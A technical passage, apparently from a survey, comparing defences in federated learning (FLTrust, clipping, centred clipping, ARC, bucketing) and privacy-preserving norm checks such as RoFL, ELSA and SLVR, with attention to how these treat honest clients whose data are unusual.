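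Rescaling also lengthens short updates. If a client sends an update of length 0.1, perhaps because the model already fits its data, rescaling in this example multiplies the update and any noise in it by ten.

### How FLTrust weights and rescales updates

FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, combines rescaling with a test of direction. The server holds a root dataset and computes a reference update r on it. In each round it then takes these steps:

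1. It computes the cosine of the angle between each client's update u_i and r. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite.
2. It sets the client's trust score, TS_i, to the cosine, or to 0 if the cosine is negative.
3. It rescales every update to the length of r, which gives (‖r‖/‖u_i‖)·u_i.
4. It averages the rescaled updates with the trust scores as weights and adds the result, multiplied by a server learning rate, to the model.

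In symbols, the average is:

(1/Σ TS_i) · Σ TS_i·(‖r‖/‖u_i‖)·u_i

A client's influence therefore depends only on the direction of its update, not on the update's length or the number of examples the client reports. If r in the four-client example points 30° above "right", the first three clients have trust scores of 0.87 and the fourth has 0.5. Each of the first three gets 28% of the weight and the fourth gets 16%.

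However, if the root data resemble only the first three clients' data, r may point exactly to the right. The fourth client's trust score is then 0, and FLTrust excludes it just as a norm filter would. Aljumaily and colleagues used the same cut-off, rejecting updates with a cosine below 0, and lost 16.5% of honest updates in runs without attackers. So rescaling protects honest clients whose updates are long, but FLTrust can still exclude those whose updates point in an unusual direction.

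#### Removing one part at a time

Cao and colleagues tested which parts of the rule matter by removing them in experiments on MNIST digits divided unevenly among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The table gives the model's error.

| Version | No attack | Scaling attack | Attack designed against FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full rule | 5% | 5% | 6% |
| No rescaling | 5% | 94% | 6% |
| Rescaling only updates longer than r | 6% | 6% | 6% |
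| Negative cosines kept as weights | 28% | 94% | 90% |
| Server's own update added with trust score 1 | 7% | 8% | 94% |

Without rescaling, the scaling attack raised the error from 5% to 94%. Multiplying an update by 100 does not change its direction, so the trust score cannot detect the attack. The attack success rate in that run was only 8%, so the oversized updates made the model inaccurate instead of planting a working backdoor.

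Rescaling only the long updates is the same as clipping them to ‖r‖ and then applying the trust scores. On this dataset, that version was within one percentage point of the full rule in all three columns, so shortening long updates provided nearly all the protection. Cao and colleagues also lengthen short updates because they expect these to come mostly from honest clients, and longer honest updates dilute the malicious ones.

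The other two versions show how much FLTrust depends on using r only to score and rescale client updates. Adding r to the average with the highest possible trust score reduces the honest clients' share and lets a small, possibly unrepresentative dataset contribute directly to the result.

Clients in these tests took one training step per round, so differences in the number of local steps could not affect the norms of honest updates. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how rescaling affects clients that train much longer than others.

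#### A test on fine-tuning in October 2026

Many federations now start from a working model and train only part of it. Perifanis and Pavlidis (2026) tested FLTrust in this setting in *Federated Art Chase*. They took an image network trained on a large public dataset and fine-tuned it centrally to recognise ten kinds of sketch. Ten clients with uneven data then trained only its last layer, which has 12,810 parameters, for 50 rounds. The server kept 1,000 images from the central stage as its root dataset.

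Malicious clients added a 32-pixel mark to a fifth of their training images and relabelled those images as doughnuts. They did not scale their updates.

| Malicious clients | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, FLTrust | Attackers' weight, plain averaging | Attackers' weight, FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 21.9% | 1.8% | 34.3% | 18.2% |
| 5 of 10 | 31.3% | 4.0% | 50.1% | 26.6% |
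| 10 of 10 | 54.7% | 50.2% | 100% | 100% |

With three or five malicious clients, FLTrust kept accuracy on ordinary sketches within 0.2 percentage points of the runs without attackers. It could not help when every client was malicious, because it can only redistribute weight among the updates it receives.

FLTrust never excluded a client in these runs. Honest clients had average trust scores of 0.38 to 0.43. Malicious clients still scored 0.16 to 0.29 because most of their data was correct. Halving the attackers' weight cut attack success by much more than half, which Perifanis and Pavlidis attribute partly to the updates having equal lengths. With five attackers, the backdoor's success rate was still rising slowly, from 3.0% to 4.0% over the last ten rounds, so it might have risen further in a longer run.

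The honest scores correspond to angles of about 65° to 68° from r, even though the root images came from the same ten classes as the clients' data. Ordinary honest updates were therefore only about 22° to 25° short of the 90° at which FLTrust gives no weight. The published scores are averages over the honest clients, so they do not show how close the most unusual client came to 90°.

### Rejecting extreme updates and clipping the rest

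A server can also use two thresholds, rejecting extremely long updates and clipping those that are only somewhat too long. A malfunctioning client that sends an update of length 200 then has no effect, and an honest client slightly over the lower threshold keeps most of its influence.

Aljumaily and colleagues' intrusion detector works this way when its optional clipping step is on. The servers reject updates longer than 3.5‖r‖ or with a cosine below −0.3, then clip the accepted ones to ‖r‖. The table compares the system with and without clipping.

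| Test | Rejection only | Rejection and clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Macro-F1, no attack | 0.708 | 0.697 |
| Macro-F1, two of ten sites send −4u | 0.696 | 0.688 |
| Macro-F1, three of ten sites know the threshold and reference | 0.571 | 0.641 |
| Attack success, backdoor update tripled in length | 0.872 | 0.048 |
| Attack success, backdoor update not scaled | 1.000 | 0.993 |

Clipping helped most against attackers who had shaped their updates to pass the tests. Clipping each update to one reference length reduced the three attackers' combined backward push from about 2.8 reference lengths to 0.84. After the server averaged over ten sites, the attackers moved the model backwards by about 0.08 reference lengths instead of 0.28.

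Clipping stopped the backdoor when the malicious update was tripled but not when it was left at its ordinary length, probably because the norm test rejected most of the tripled updates. Clipping alone cannot explain the difference, since once both are clipped, the tripled update points the same way as the ordinary one and is at least as long. Early in training, the median honest update had length 1.22r, and tripling an update of that length gives 3.66r, just above the limit of 3.5r. Any tripled updates that passed the test would have entered the average at up to 3.5r without clipping, enough to plant the backdoor, but clipping limited them to r.

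Without an attack, clipping lowered macro-F1 by only 0.011, even though more than half of the honest updates in early rounds were longer than r and were therefore shortened. In the same federation, rejecting every update longer than 1.5‖r‖, a looser limit, lowered macro-F1 by 0.020. Aljumaily and colleagues did not report how much influence the sites with unusual traffic kept after clipping, so the comparison shows only the average effect.

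To weaken the unscaled backdoor, they also added noise and capped each parameter of the final average at three times its value in r plus a small allowance. Attack success fell to 0.150 and macro-F1 to 0.680. The trimmed mean did better on both, with attack success of 0.054 and macro-F1 of 0.690. Capping individual parameters also limits what honest sites can teach the model about features that the root data hardly use.

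Other hybrids combine clipping or a size check with different tests. FLAME, for example, groups updates by direction, drops the smaller groups, and clips the remaining updates. An honest client with an unusual class mix may therefore be excluded because of its update's direction, even though a long update alone would not exclude it.

In *Defending the Edge*, Obioma, Sun and Mustafa (2025) use two filters in a defence called FeRA. The first flags clients whose updates change the model's internal representations in unusually uniform and mutually similar ways, which they found typical of backdoors. The second flags updates with inflated spectral norms, a measure of how much a layer's weight matrix can stretch its input. FeRA isolates clients flagged by either filter, and backdoors succeeded about 1.67% of the time on average across uneven divisions of data. An honest client with unusual data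 is unlikely to trigger the first filter, because its update does not resemble other clients' updates, but it could trigger the second.

### Centred clipping

Clipping limits the distance of an update from zero. Centred clipping instead limits its distance from a central estimate v, such as the previous round's average:

new v = v + (1/n)·Σ (u_i − v)·min(1, τ/‖u_i − v‖)

Here τ is the largest permitted distance. No client can move the estimate by more than τ/n in one step, and the server can repeat the step with the new v.

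In the four-client example, suppose v is (1, 0) and τ = 3. The three ordinary updates equal v. The fourth, (0, 6), is 6.08 away from v, so the server shortens the difference by about half, and the estimate moves to (0.88, 0.74). As with ordinary clipping, the fourth client still has some influence, but less. The two methods differ when an update has an ordinary length but points the opposite way, such as (−1, 0). With a threshold of 1, norm clipping would leave this update unchanged, while centred clipping would halve its distance from v.

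Karimireddy and colleagues proposed the method because the median, the geometric median and Krum all estimate the middle of the updates and discard the tail, even when there is no attack. They trained on MNIST with half of the examples from one class, a quarter from a second and progressively fewer from each of the others. With each rule, the model learned only the two most common of the ten classes.

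Suppose clients' values for one parameter follow a skewed distribution with a mean of 1.5 and a median of about 1.26. A server that takes the median will underestimate the mean by about 0.24, however many honest clients it has. Centred clipping with a wide radius gives the mean, and a narrower radius gives a value between the median and the mean.

#### Attacks on the centre

Attackers can see the centre used as the reference for clipping, since the server has to send clients the updated model. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022) presents an attack in which malicious clients work out the centre from the server's broadcasts. They then send updates close enough to it to escape clipping, with a disturbance at right angles to the reference. The attack lowered the accuracy of centred clipping and other robust rules by up to 33% in image classification.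 Clipping still limits each client in every round, but the attackers' pushes add up across rounds, as they do under a norm filter.

#### The error that remains

Wang, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning Via Truncated-Quadratic Loss for Heterogeneous Data*, proved that centred clipping is equivalent to minimising the Huber loss. This loss grows with the square of the distance up to τ and linearly beyond it, so even a very distant update still influences the result.

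They also calculated the resulting error. Let δ be the share of attackers and S² the average squared distance of honest updates from their own mean. If all the attackers pull in the same direction, and δ is not too large, the squared error of the aggregate is:

δ/(1 − 2δ) · S²

| Share of attackers | Squared error, as a multiple of S² | Error, as a multiple of S |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 0.35 |
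| 20% | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The error is zero if the honest updates are identical, and it grows as the honest clients' data become more different. The factor δ/(1 − 2δ) equals f/(n − 2f), the smallest constant that any aggregation rule can guarantee in the worst case. The error of centred clipping here is therefore no larger than the best possible guarantee, but a rule that recognises distant attackers can have a much smaller error than its guarantee.

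Wang, Sheng and colleagues propose such a rule, which gives no influence to any update farther than τ from the centre. In their example, the error vanished when the attackers were far away. The rule still rejects updates, by distance instead of norm, and it can exclude honest clients. With the ideal radius and an accurate centre, τ is √((n − f)/f) times S. Since the squared distances of the n − f honest updates add up to (n − f)·S², fewer than f of them can lie beyond τ. A server set up to tolerate one attacker would therefore exclude no honest client, but one set up to tolerate four could exclude up to three, and they would be the most unusual ones. In practice the server also has to estimate S without knowing which updates are honest.

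### Setting the clipping threshold from the round's updates

A fixed clipping threshold has the same problem as a fixed rejection threshold, because the norms of honest updates change during training. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *The Vital Role of Gradient Clipping in Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Learning*, found that the effect of a fixed clipping threshold also depends on the attack. They spread MNIST very unevenly over ten honest clients and added three attackers. Clipping gradients to a maximum length of 2 before taking a trimmed mean worked well against attackers who reversed their gradients, but failed completely against attackers who changed their labels.

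Fixed clipping provably breaks the formal guarantee of the aggregation rule applied after it. If every honest client sends (3, 0), for example, the guarantee requires the server to return exactly (3, 0), but with a fixed limit of 2 it returns (2, 0). Norm filters also fail to meet this guarantee.

Their alternative, Adaptive Robust Clipping or ARC, sets the limit in each round:

1. The server sorts the updates by length.
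2. It computes k = 2·(f/n)·(n − f), rounded down, where f is the number of attackers it wants to withstand.
3. It shortens the k longest updates to the length of the next longest.
4. It passes all n updates to a robust rule, such as the trimmed mean.

For n = 4 and f = 1, k is 1, so the server shortens the update of length 6 to length 1. For 100 clients and f = 20, it shortens the 32 longest updates to the length of the 33rd. Because k is never smaller than f, at least one of the k + 1 longest updates is honest, and the limit cannot exceed that update's length. After clipping, no attacker's update can therefore be longer than the longest update sent by an honest client.

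ARC preserves the guarantee of the aggregation rule applied after it, with a constant at most three times as large. In the experiments of Allouah and colleagues, it improved accuracy under attack most when the data were very uneven or the number of attackers was close to the maximum the rule could tolerate. For uneven data, a general limit rules out any guarantee once attackers make up a share of 1/(2 + D²) of clients, but it assumes that training may start from any model. Allouah and colleagues showed that ARC can do better than this limit if training starts from a model at which honest clients' gradients are not too large.

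ARC shortens the k longest updates regardless of who sent them, so it can shorten honest ones too. If a server prepares for 20 attackers among 100 clients and there are none, ARC still shortens the 32 longest honest updates in every round. If a client with unusual data sent one of these, its update still goes to the next aggregation rule, at the same length as 32 others. If that rule is the trimmed mean, it may still discard the update's extreme values.

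### Bucketing

Bucketing reduces the differences between updates before the server looks for outliers. The server shuffles the clients, splits them into groups of s, averages each group and applies a robust rule to the group averages. With s = 2, unrelated differences partly cancel, so a group average is typically closer to the overall mean than a single update is, by a factor of about 1.4.

This helps honest clients whose updates are only moderately unusual. In the four-client example, however, the long update is grouped with an ordinary one, and their average has length 3.04 if they are at right angles. A norm filter with B = 3 would reject the group, excluding both clients. Because the groups change from round to round, a different ordinary client would be excluded each time.

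Averaging updates in pairs also helps attackers. If each attacker lands in a different pair, the number of affected inputs stays the same while the total number of inputs halves. Wang, Sheng and colleagues note that a rule that normally tolerates attackers making up to half of the clients then tolerates only a quarter in the worst case. Under a norm limit of B, each attacked pair can contribute an average of length B, and there are only n/2 pairs, so the most that f attackers among n clients can contribute to the final average rises from f·B/n to 2f·B/n.

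### Does clipping bias the model against unusual clients?

If the longest updates come from clients whose data is rare or poorly fitted by the model, shortening them favours the other clients. Al-Masri argues that clipping and the geometric median reduce the weight of honest clients with unusual data even when nobody is attacking, because neither method ever switches off completely. He tested the geometric median but not clipping. Under an attack that stayed within the spread of honest updates, the geometric median reached 60.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 68.1% for plain averaging.

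The earlier one-parameter example shows how the bias arises. Nine clients have their best model at 0 and one has it at 10, so the best shared model is 1, but a norm filter at three times the median moved the model to 0. With clipping at a constant B = 3, training stops at about 0.81, where the nine clients' updates balance the tenth client's clipped update. The tenth client's loss there is 42.2, compared with 40.5 at the best shared model and 50 when the server excludes it. With B = 1, training stops at 0.27 and the tenth client's loss rises to 47.3.

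A threshold tied to the median removes this advantage. With clipping at three times the round's median, the model still ends at 0. As the model approaches the nine clients' optimum, their updates shrink, which lowers the median and therefore the maximum length of the tenth client's update. That update can offset at most three of the other nine. Noise from small batches would keep the median above zero in real training, but the example suggests that replacing rejection with clipping is not enough if the threshold follows the majority.

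#### Evidence from differential privacy

Clipping is a standard step in training with differential privacy, which hides whether any one client took part. The server limits the length of every update and then adds noise in proportion to the limit. A lower limit requires less noise, so the server's operator has a reason to clip far more heavily than is necessary to defend against scaling attacks.

In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' clipping experiments, AlexNet lost much more accuracy under heavy clipping when clients held different mixes of digits. This was a loss of overall accuracy, so it does not show which clients lost most.

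The noise can also reduce performance more on rare data than on common data, as it did for the Southwest planes in the tests by Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues. Aljumaily and colleagues also saw a large drop in performance at higher noise levels. Without an attack, their detector's macro-F1 fell to 0.615 at the highest level they tried, and they still considered the privacy guarantee too weak to be meaningful.

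#### Replies to the objection

The bias from norm clipping depends on the threshold B that the server sets. Contrary to Al-Masri's general description, clipping does not affect honest updates when all of them are shorter than B. In Sun and colleagues' experiment with handwritten digits, a threshold of 3 left nearly all honest updates unchanged. However, a higher threshold also lets attackers submit larger updates. With ARC and full rescaling, the server cannot avoid the bias by raising a threshold, because ARC shortens a fixed number of updates and full rescaling changes every one.

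Clipping also does little harm when honest updates have similar lengths, because shortening them all by about the same factor acts like a lower learning rate and leaves each client's share of the average nearly unchanged. This may be why ResNet-18 lost so much less accuracy than AlexNet.

A lasting bias also requires that no single model fits every client's data. If one does, all updates are zero at that model, and clipping does not change them. A hospital with rare cases then pushes the model towards those cases by up to B/n in every round until the model has learned them. Clipping slows this learning, but a filter that rejects the hospital's update every round prevents it. If hospitals label the same scans differently, no model fits all of their data, and clipping moves the compromise towards the majority.

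Clipping also did only modest measured harm on naturally divided data, as Malkani's tests of centred clipping on hospital data showed. An operator can check for bias against clients with unusual data by recording how much the server shortens each client's updates and comparing this with the model's accuracy on that client's own data.

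## Checking norms when updates are hidden from the server

The server has to know an update's norm to reject, clip or rescale it. The simplest way to get the norm is to read every update in full, but many federations do not allow this because updates reveal so much about the clients' data. For instance, a server operator could use the class mixes that Aljumaily and colleagues recovered from updates to learn which kinds of attack each oilfield site had experienced. Other privacy attacks reconstruct individual training examples.

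### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server compute the sum of the updates without seeing any individual update. In a common version, clients add random masks that cancel out in the sum. Suppose three clients have the values 2, 5 and 1 for a parameter, and their masks are 40, −55 and 15. The server receives 42, −50 and 16, which add up to the true sum, 8. Real systems do this arithmetic modulo a large number, so each masked value looks random on its own.

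The masks also hide the individual norms that filters check. In the example with 100 clients, if all the updates are at right angles to each other, the sum of 99 honest updates of length 2 has length about 20. Adding a malicious update of length 200 would raise this to about 201. The server could tell that something was wrong, but not which client to reject.

Rules such as the trimmed mean, the median and Krum compare clients' updates with one another. Rathee, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *ELSA*, consider these rules too demanding to run inside a cryptographic protocol. A norm check is much simpler, because each client's result depends only on the length of its update and a public bound. *ScionFL* (2022) argues that checking clients separately is also a weakness. Stronger attacks, such as Min-Max, keep malicious updates within the spread of the honest ones, and countering them requires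 information about all the updates.

### A proof from each client

In *RoFL*, a single server checks norms with zero-knowledge proofs. Such a proof convinces the server that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A round works as follows:

1. The server announces the bound B. It estimates B from an update on public data or uses a multiple of the median length that clients report.
2. Each client trains, clips its update to B if necessary and rounds the entries to small integers.
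3. The client masks each entry and sends it as a commitment, an encoded value that the client cannot change later.
4. The client also sends a proof that the committed entries form an update shorter than B.
5. The server checks the proofs. If one fails, it discards that update and flags the client as corrupt.
6. The server combines the remaining commitments and recovers only the sum of the updates.

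The proof has to limit the size of each entry as well as the total, because cryptographic arithmetic wraps around. Modulo 101, for example, the update (10, 1) has a squared length of 100 + 1 = 101, which wraps to 0. Without a limit on each entry, a malicious client could use this to make a very long update look short.

These proofs add a lot of communication and computation. For a model with 262,000 parameters, each client sends 75 MB, which is 72 times the size of the plain update. Creating the proof takes 157 seconds on a strong machine and 514 seconds on a weaker one, and the server takes about 20 seconds to check each client.

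Compressing the updates reduces running time and traffic. On an image task with a 273,000-parameter model, training only 40,000 numbers per update cut the running time from 106 times that of ordinary secure aggregation (extrapolated from shorter runs) to 10 times, and the traffic from 36 times to 5 times. Accuracy fell from 85% to 82%.

### Two servers with half the information each

Two organisations that each run a server and do not collude can check norms without such heavy proofs. Each client splits every entry of its update into two random-looking shares, one for each server. Working modulo 100, for example, it could split 7 into 63 and 44, which add up to 107 and wrap to 7. Neither share alone reveals anything about the entry. Each server adds up the shares it holds, and adding the two totals gives the sum of the updates.

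Adding shares is easy, but computing a length also requires squaring hidden numbers. In ELSA, the client supplies shares of a random number a and of its square. For an entry z, the servers reveal only the difference e = z − a, which looks random. They then use

z² = e² + 2ea + a²

With z = 7 and a = 20, e is −13, and the formula gives 169 − 520 + 400 = 49. Each server can compute its share of the result by itself. A malicious client could supply a false square, so the servers check the numbers before using them. They add up the squares, compare the total with B² and reveal only whether the update passes.

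Rathee and colleagues report that this is 146 to 305 times faster than RoFL with 48 clients. For the model with 273,000 parameters, a round took 7.3 seconds instead of 2,229. Total traffic was similar, at about 4 GB. The comparison uses RoFL's published times, which are extrapolated for the two larger of the three models. The 146-fold figure is for the smallest model, whose time was measured.

*PINE* (Rothblum, Omri and colleagues, 2023) aims to reduce how much data clients send. Earlier proofs for two servers encoded every bit of every entry separately, which increased traffic by more than 1,500%. PINE first checks that the wrapped sum of squares is within the bound, then multiplies the update by a few random vectors with entries of −1, 0 and 1. If the true sum of squares has wrapped around, at least one of the products is very likely to be large.

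Only those few products need detailed proofs, so PINE adds 22% to the traffic of sending shares for 10,000 parameters and 0.13% for 10 million, with shares taking 64 bits per parameter. PINE enforces the exact bound, whereas an earlier low-traffic protocol might accept updates up to 50 times the bound. With B = 3, an attacker could then send an update of length 150.

#### Where the 19-fold cost comes from

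Aljumaily and colleagues' system, PVBRF-ID, adds a public record to the two-server design. The servers publish B = κ‖r‖, and each site sends them its shares and commitments. The servers test each update, then publish one accept bit per site and the totals of the accepted shares. Anyone can then check that the totals match the commitments of the accepted sites.

With ten sites and 2,319 parameters, each round needed 1.72 MiB of traffic, about 19.4 times what the sites would upload in plain federated averaging.

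| Traffic | Multiple of the plain upload |
|---|---|
| Sites send shares and commitments | 8.0 |
| Servers compute the norms | 8.0 |
| Servers make the pass-or-fail comparisons for the norm and direction tests | 2.6 (estimate) |
| Servers publish the totals | 0.8 |

For a remote wellhead on a satellite link, the eightfold increase in upload size matters most, because the other traffic is between the servers or on the public record. The direction test added only 640 bytes beyond its share of the comparisons, since most of its arithmetic needs no communication. Clipping the accepted updates would raise the total to about 27 times the plain upload, but this is also an estimate.

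The implementation by Aljumaily and colleagues is incomplete. They simulated the secure comparison, the proofs that each entry is small enough, the supply of random numbers for the multiplications, and the clipping and noise steps. They also switched off the commitments during the training runs, but this does not change which updates pass. The accuracy results therefore show what the rule would do if the cryptography worked as intended, but the full overhead is still uncertain.

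#### Hiding the decision as well

In SLVR, by Choi and colleagues, three computing parties hold shares of each update. They compute all the norms, find the median, and compare each norm with a multiple of the median, without revealing any of these values. They then multiply each update by a hidden 1 or 0, so nobody learns which clients the system rejected.

With 20 clients and the small LeNet-5 model, the norm check took 1.8 seconds on a simulated local network and 8.9 seconds on a slower one, with 84 MB of traffic. With the much larger ResNet-18, it took 370 seconds on the local network and 818 seconds on the slower one, with 9.6 GB of traffic. Choi and colleagues ran all the parties on one laptop and assumed that they followed the protocol, so a real deployment against dishonest parties would take more time and traffic.

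#### Can the servers be trusted not to collude?

If the two servers in PVBRF-ID pool their shares, they can read every update. When Aljumaily and colleagues simulated this, the servers recovered each site's mix of classes as accurately as if the updates had not been hidden.

*RoFL* reports that organisations have struggled to set up non-colluding servers, even with help from non-profits. Rathee and colleagues reply that Firefox's usage statistics and the analysis of COVID-19 exposure notifications already rely on such servers. Setting them up seems easier in a federation of hospitals or companies, where members can run the servers themselves, than in a phone service run by one company.

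Franzese, Dziedzic and colleagues (2023), in *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning*, remove the permanent servers. In each round, a random committee of clients aggregates the updates, and the protocol protects them as long as most of the committee is honest. This also addresses a weakness of ordinary secure aggregation, where a malicious server can send out a model designed to make even the sum of the updates reveal clients' data. With 1,000 clients and 100,000 parameters, one version took about 46 seconds of processor time per round, though it used a robust rule other than a norm filter.

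### What happens to honest clients with long updates

The systems differ most for honest clients in whether they know the bound before they send their updates.

| System | Who learns whether a client passed | Is the bound known before upload? | What happens to a long honest update |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoFL* | The server | Yes | The client clips it, and it passes |
| Rathee and colleagues | Both servers | Yes | The client clips it, and it passes |
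| Aljumaily and colleagues | Everyone | Yes | The servers reject it |
| Choi and colleagues | No one | No | The system drops it silently |

When clients know the bound B, they can clip their own updates. A hospital with unusual patients then loses some influence instead of all of it, and the check rejects only clients that ignore the bound. The server does not have to verify that a client clipped its update. Franzese and colleagues show, for a wider class of rules, that a client only needs to prove that honest processing could have produced its result. Any update whose norm is at most B meets this condition.

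The sites in PVBRF-ID could also clip their updates to B, because the servers publish B before the sites send anything. Clipping would have prevented the norm rejections at κ = 1.5, but it would not help an update that fails the direction test. In Choi and colleagues' experiment with house-number photographs, the norm-bound baseline was meant to represent RoFL and ELSA, but it was harsher than either because it rejected long honest updates outright.

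The server has to fix the bound before it sees the updates, and a bound that is too low slows training. In the *RoFL* experiments, a bound of 1.5 times the median reported length stopped backdoors on common inputs without slowing training. That result is for the shared model as a whole and does not show how well the model worked for the clients that clipped their updates most.

#### Appealing against a rejection

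Proving the length of its update does not help a client that was rejected for that length. To show that the length came from rare cases in its data and not from an attack or a fault, the client would have to reveal something about that data, which the system is meant to keep private. The operator cannot inspect the update either. In RoFL, an honest client whose software fails to clip correctly gets the same "corrupt" label as an attacker.

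A rejection may also be the server's fault. PVBRF-ID's public record shows whether the servers included every update they accepted, but does not prove that their decisions were correct. In ELSA, a malicious server can cause the other server to drop an honest client, and the protocol does not always reveal whether the client or the malicious server cheated. Rathee and colleagues suggest that the honest server watch for clients that are dropped frequently.

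SLVR hides its decisions, which prevents even this. If the system dropped the same hospital in every round, neither the hospital nor the operator would find out from the protocol. They would have to notice that the model performed poorly on the hospital's patients.

### What the accept bit reveals

An accept bit can reveal that a client's data are unusual. At κ = 1.5, PVBRF-ID rejected 66.3% of updates from the least typical third of sites and 17.6% from the most typical third. If an observer knows that a site belongs to one of these two groups and considers them equally likely, one rejection raises the probability that the site is in the least typical group from 50% to 79%. Further rejections would strengthen the evidence, and other sites could collect it too because PVBRF-ID publishes the bits.

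With a looser bound of κ = 3.5, the bits revealed little. A site's acceptances had a correlation of −0.04 with how unusual its data were, and the servers rejected no honest updates in three of the ten runs. Aljumaily and colleagues did not test an observer who combines the bits with the totals published in each round.

Rejections also make the total more revealing, because it combines fewer updates. If the servers accept only one client, the total is that client's update. ELSA's servers therefore reveal the total only if they have accepted more than a set share of clients.

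If clients clip their own updates to the bound, every honest client passes the norm check, so its accept bit reveals nothing about its data and its update stays in the total. However, if the server sets the bound from the median of reported update lengths, as RoFL allows, clients have to reveal their lengths. *RoFL* considers this a marginal loss of privacy, but a length reveals more than an accept bit, and an unusually long update can come from unusual data. Cryptographic protocols can compute an approximate median without revealing individual lengths, with additional overhead.
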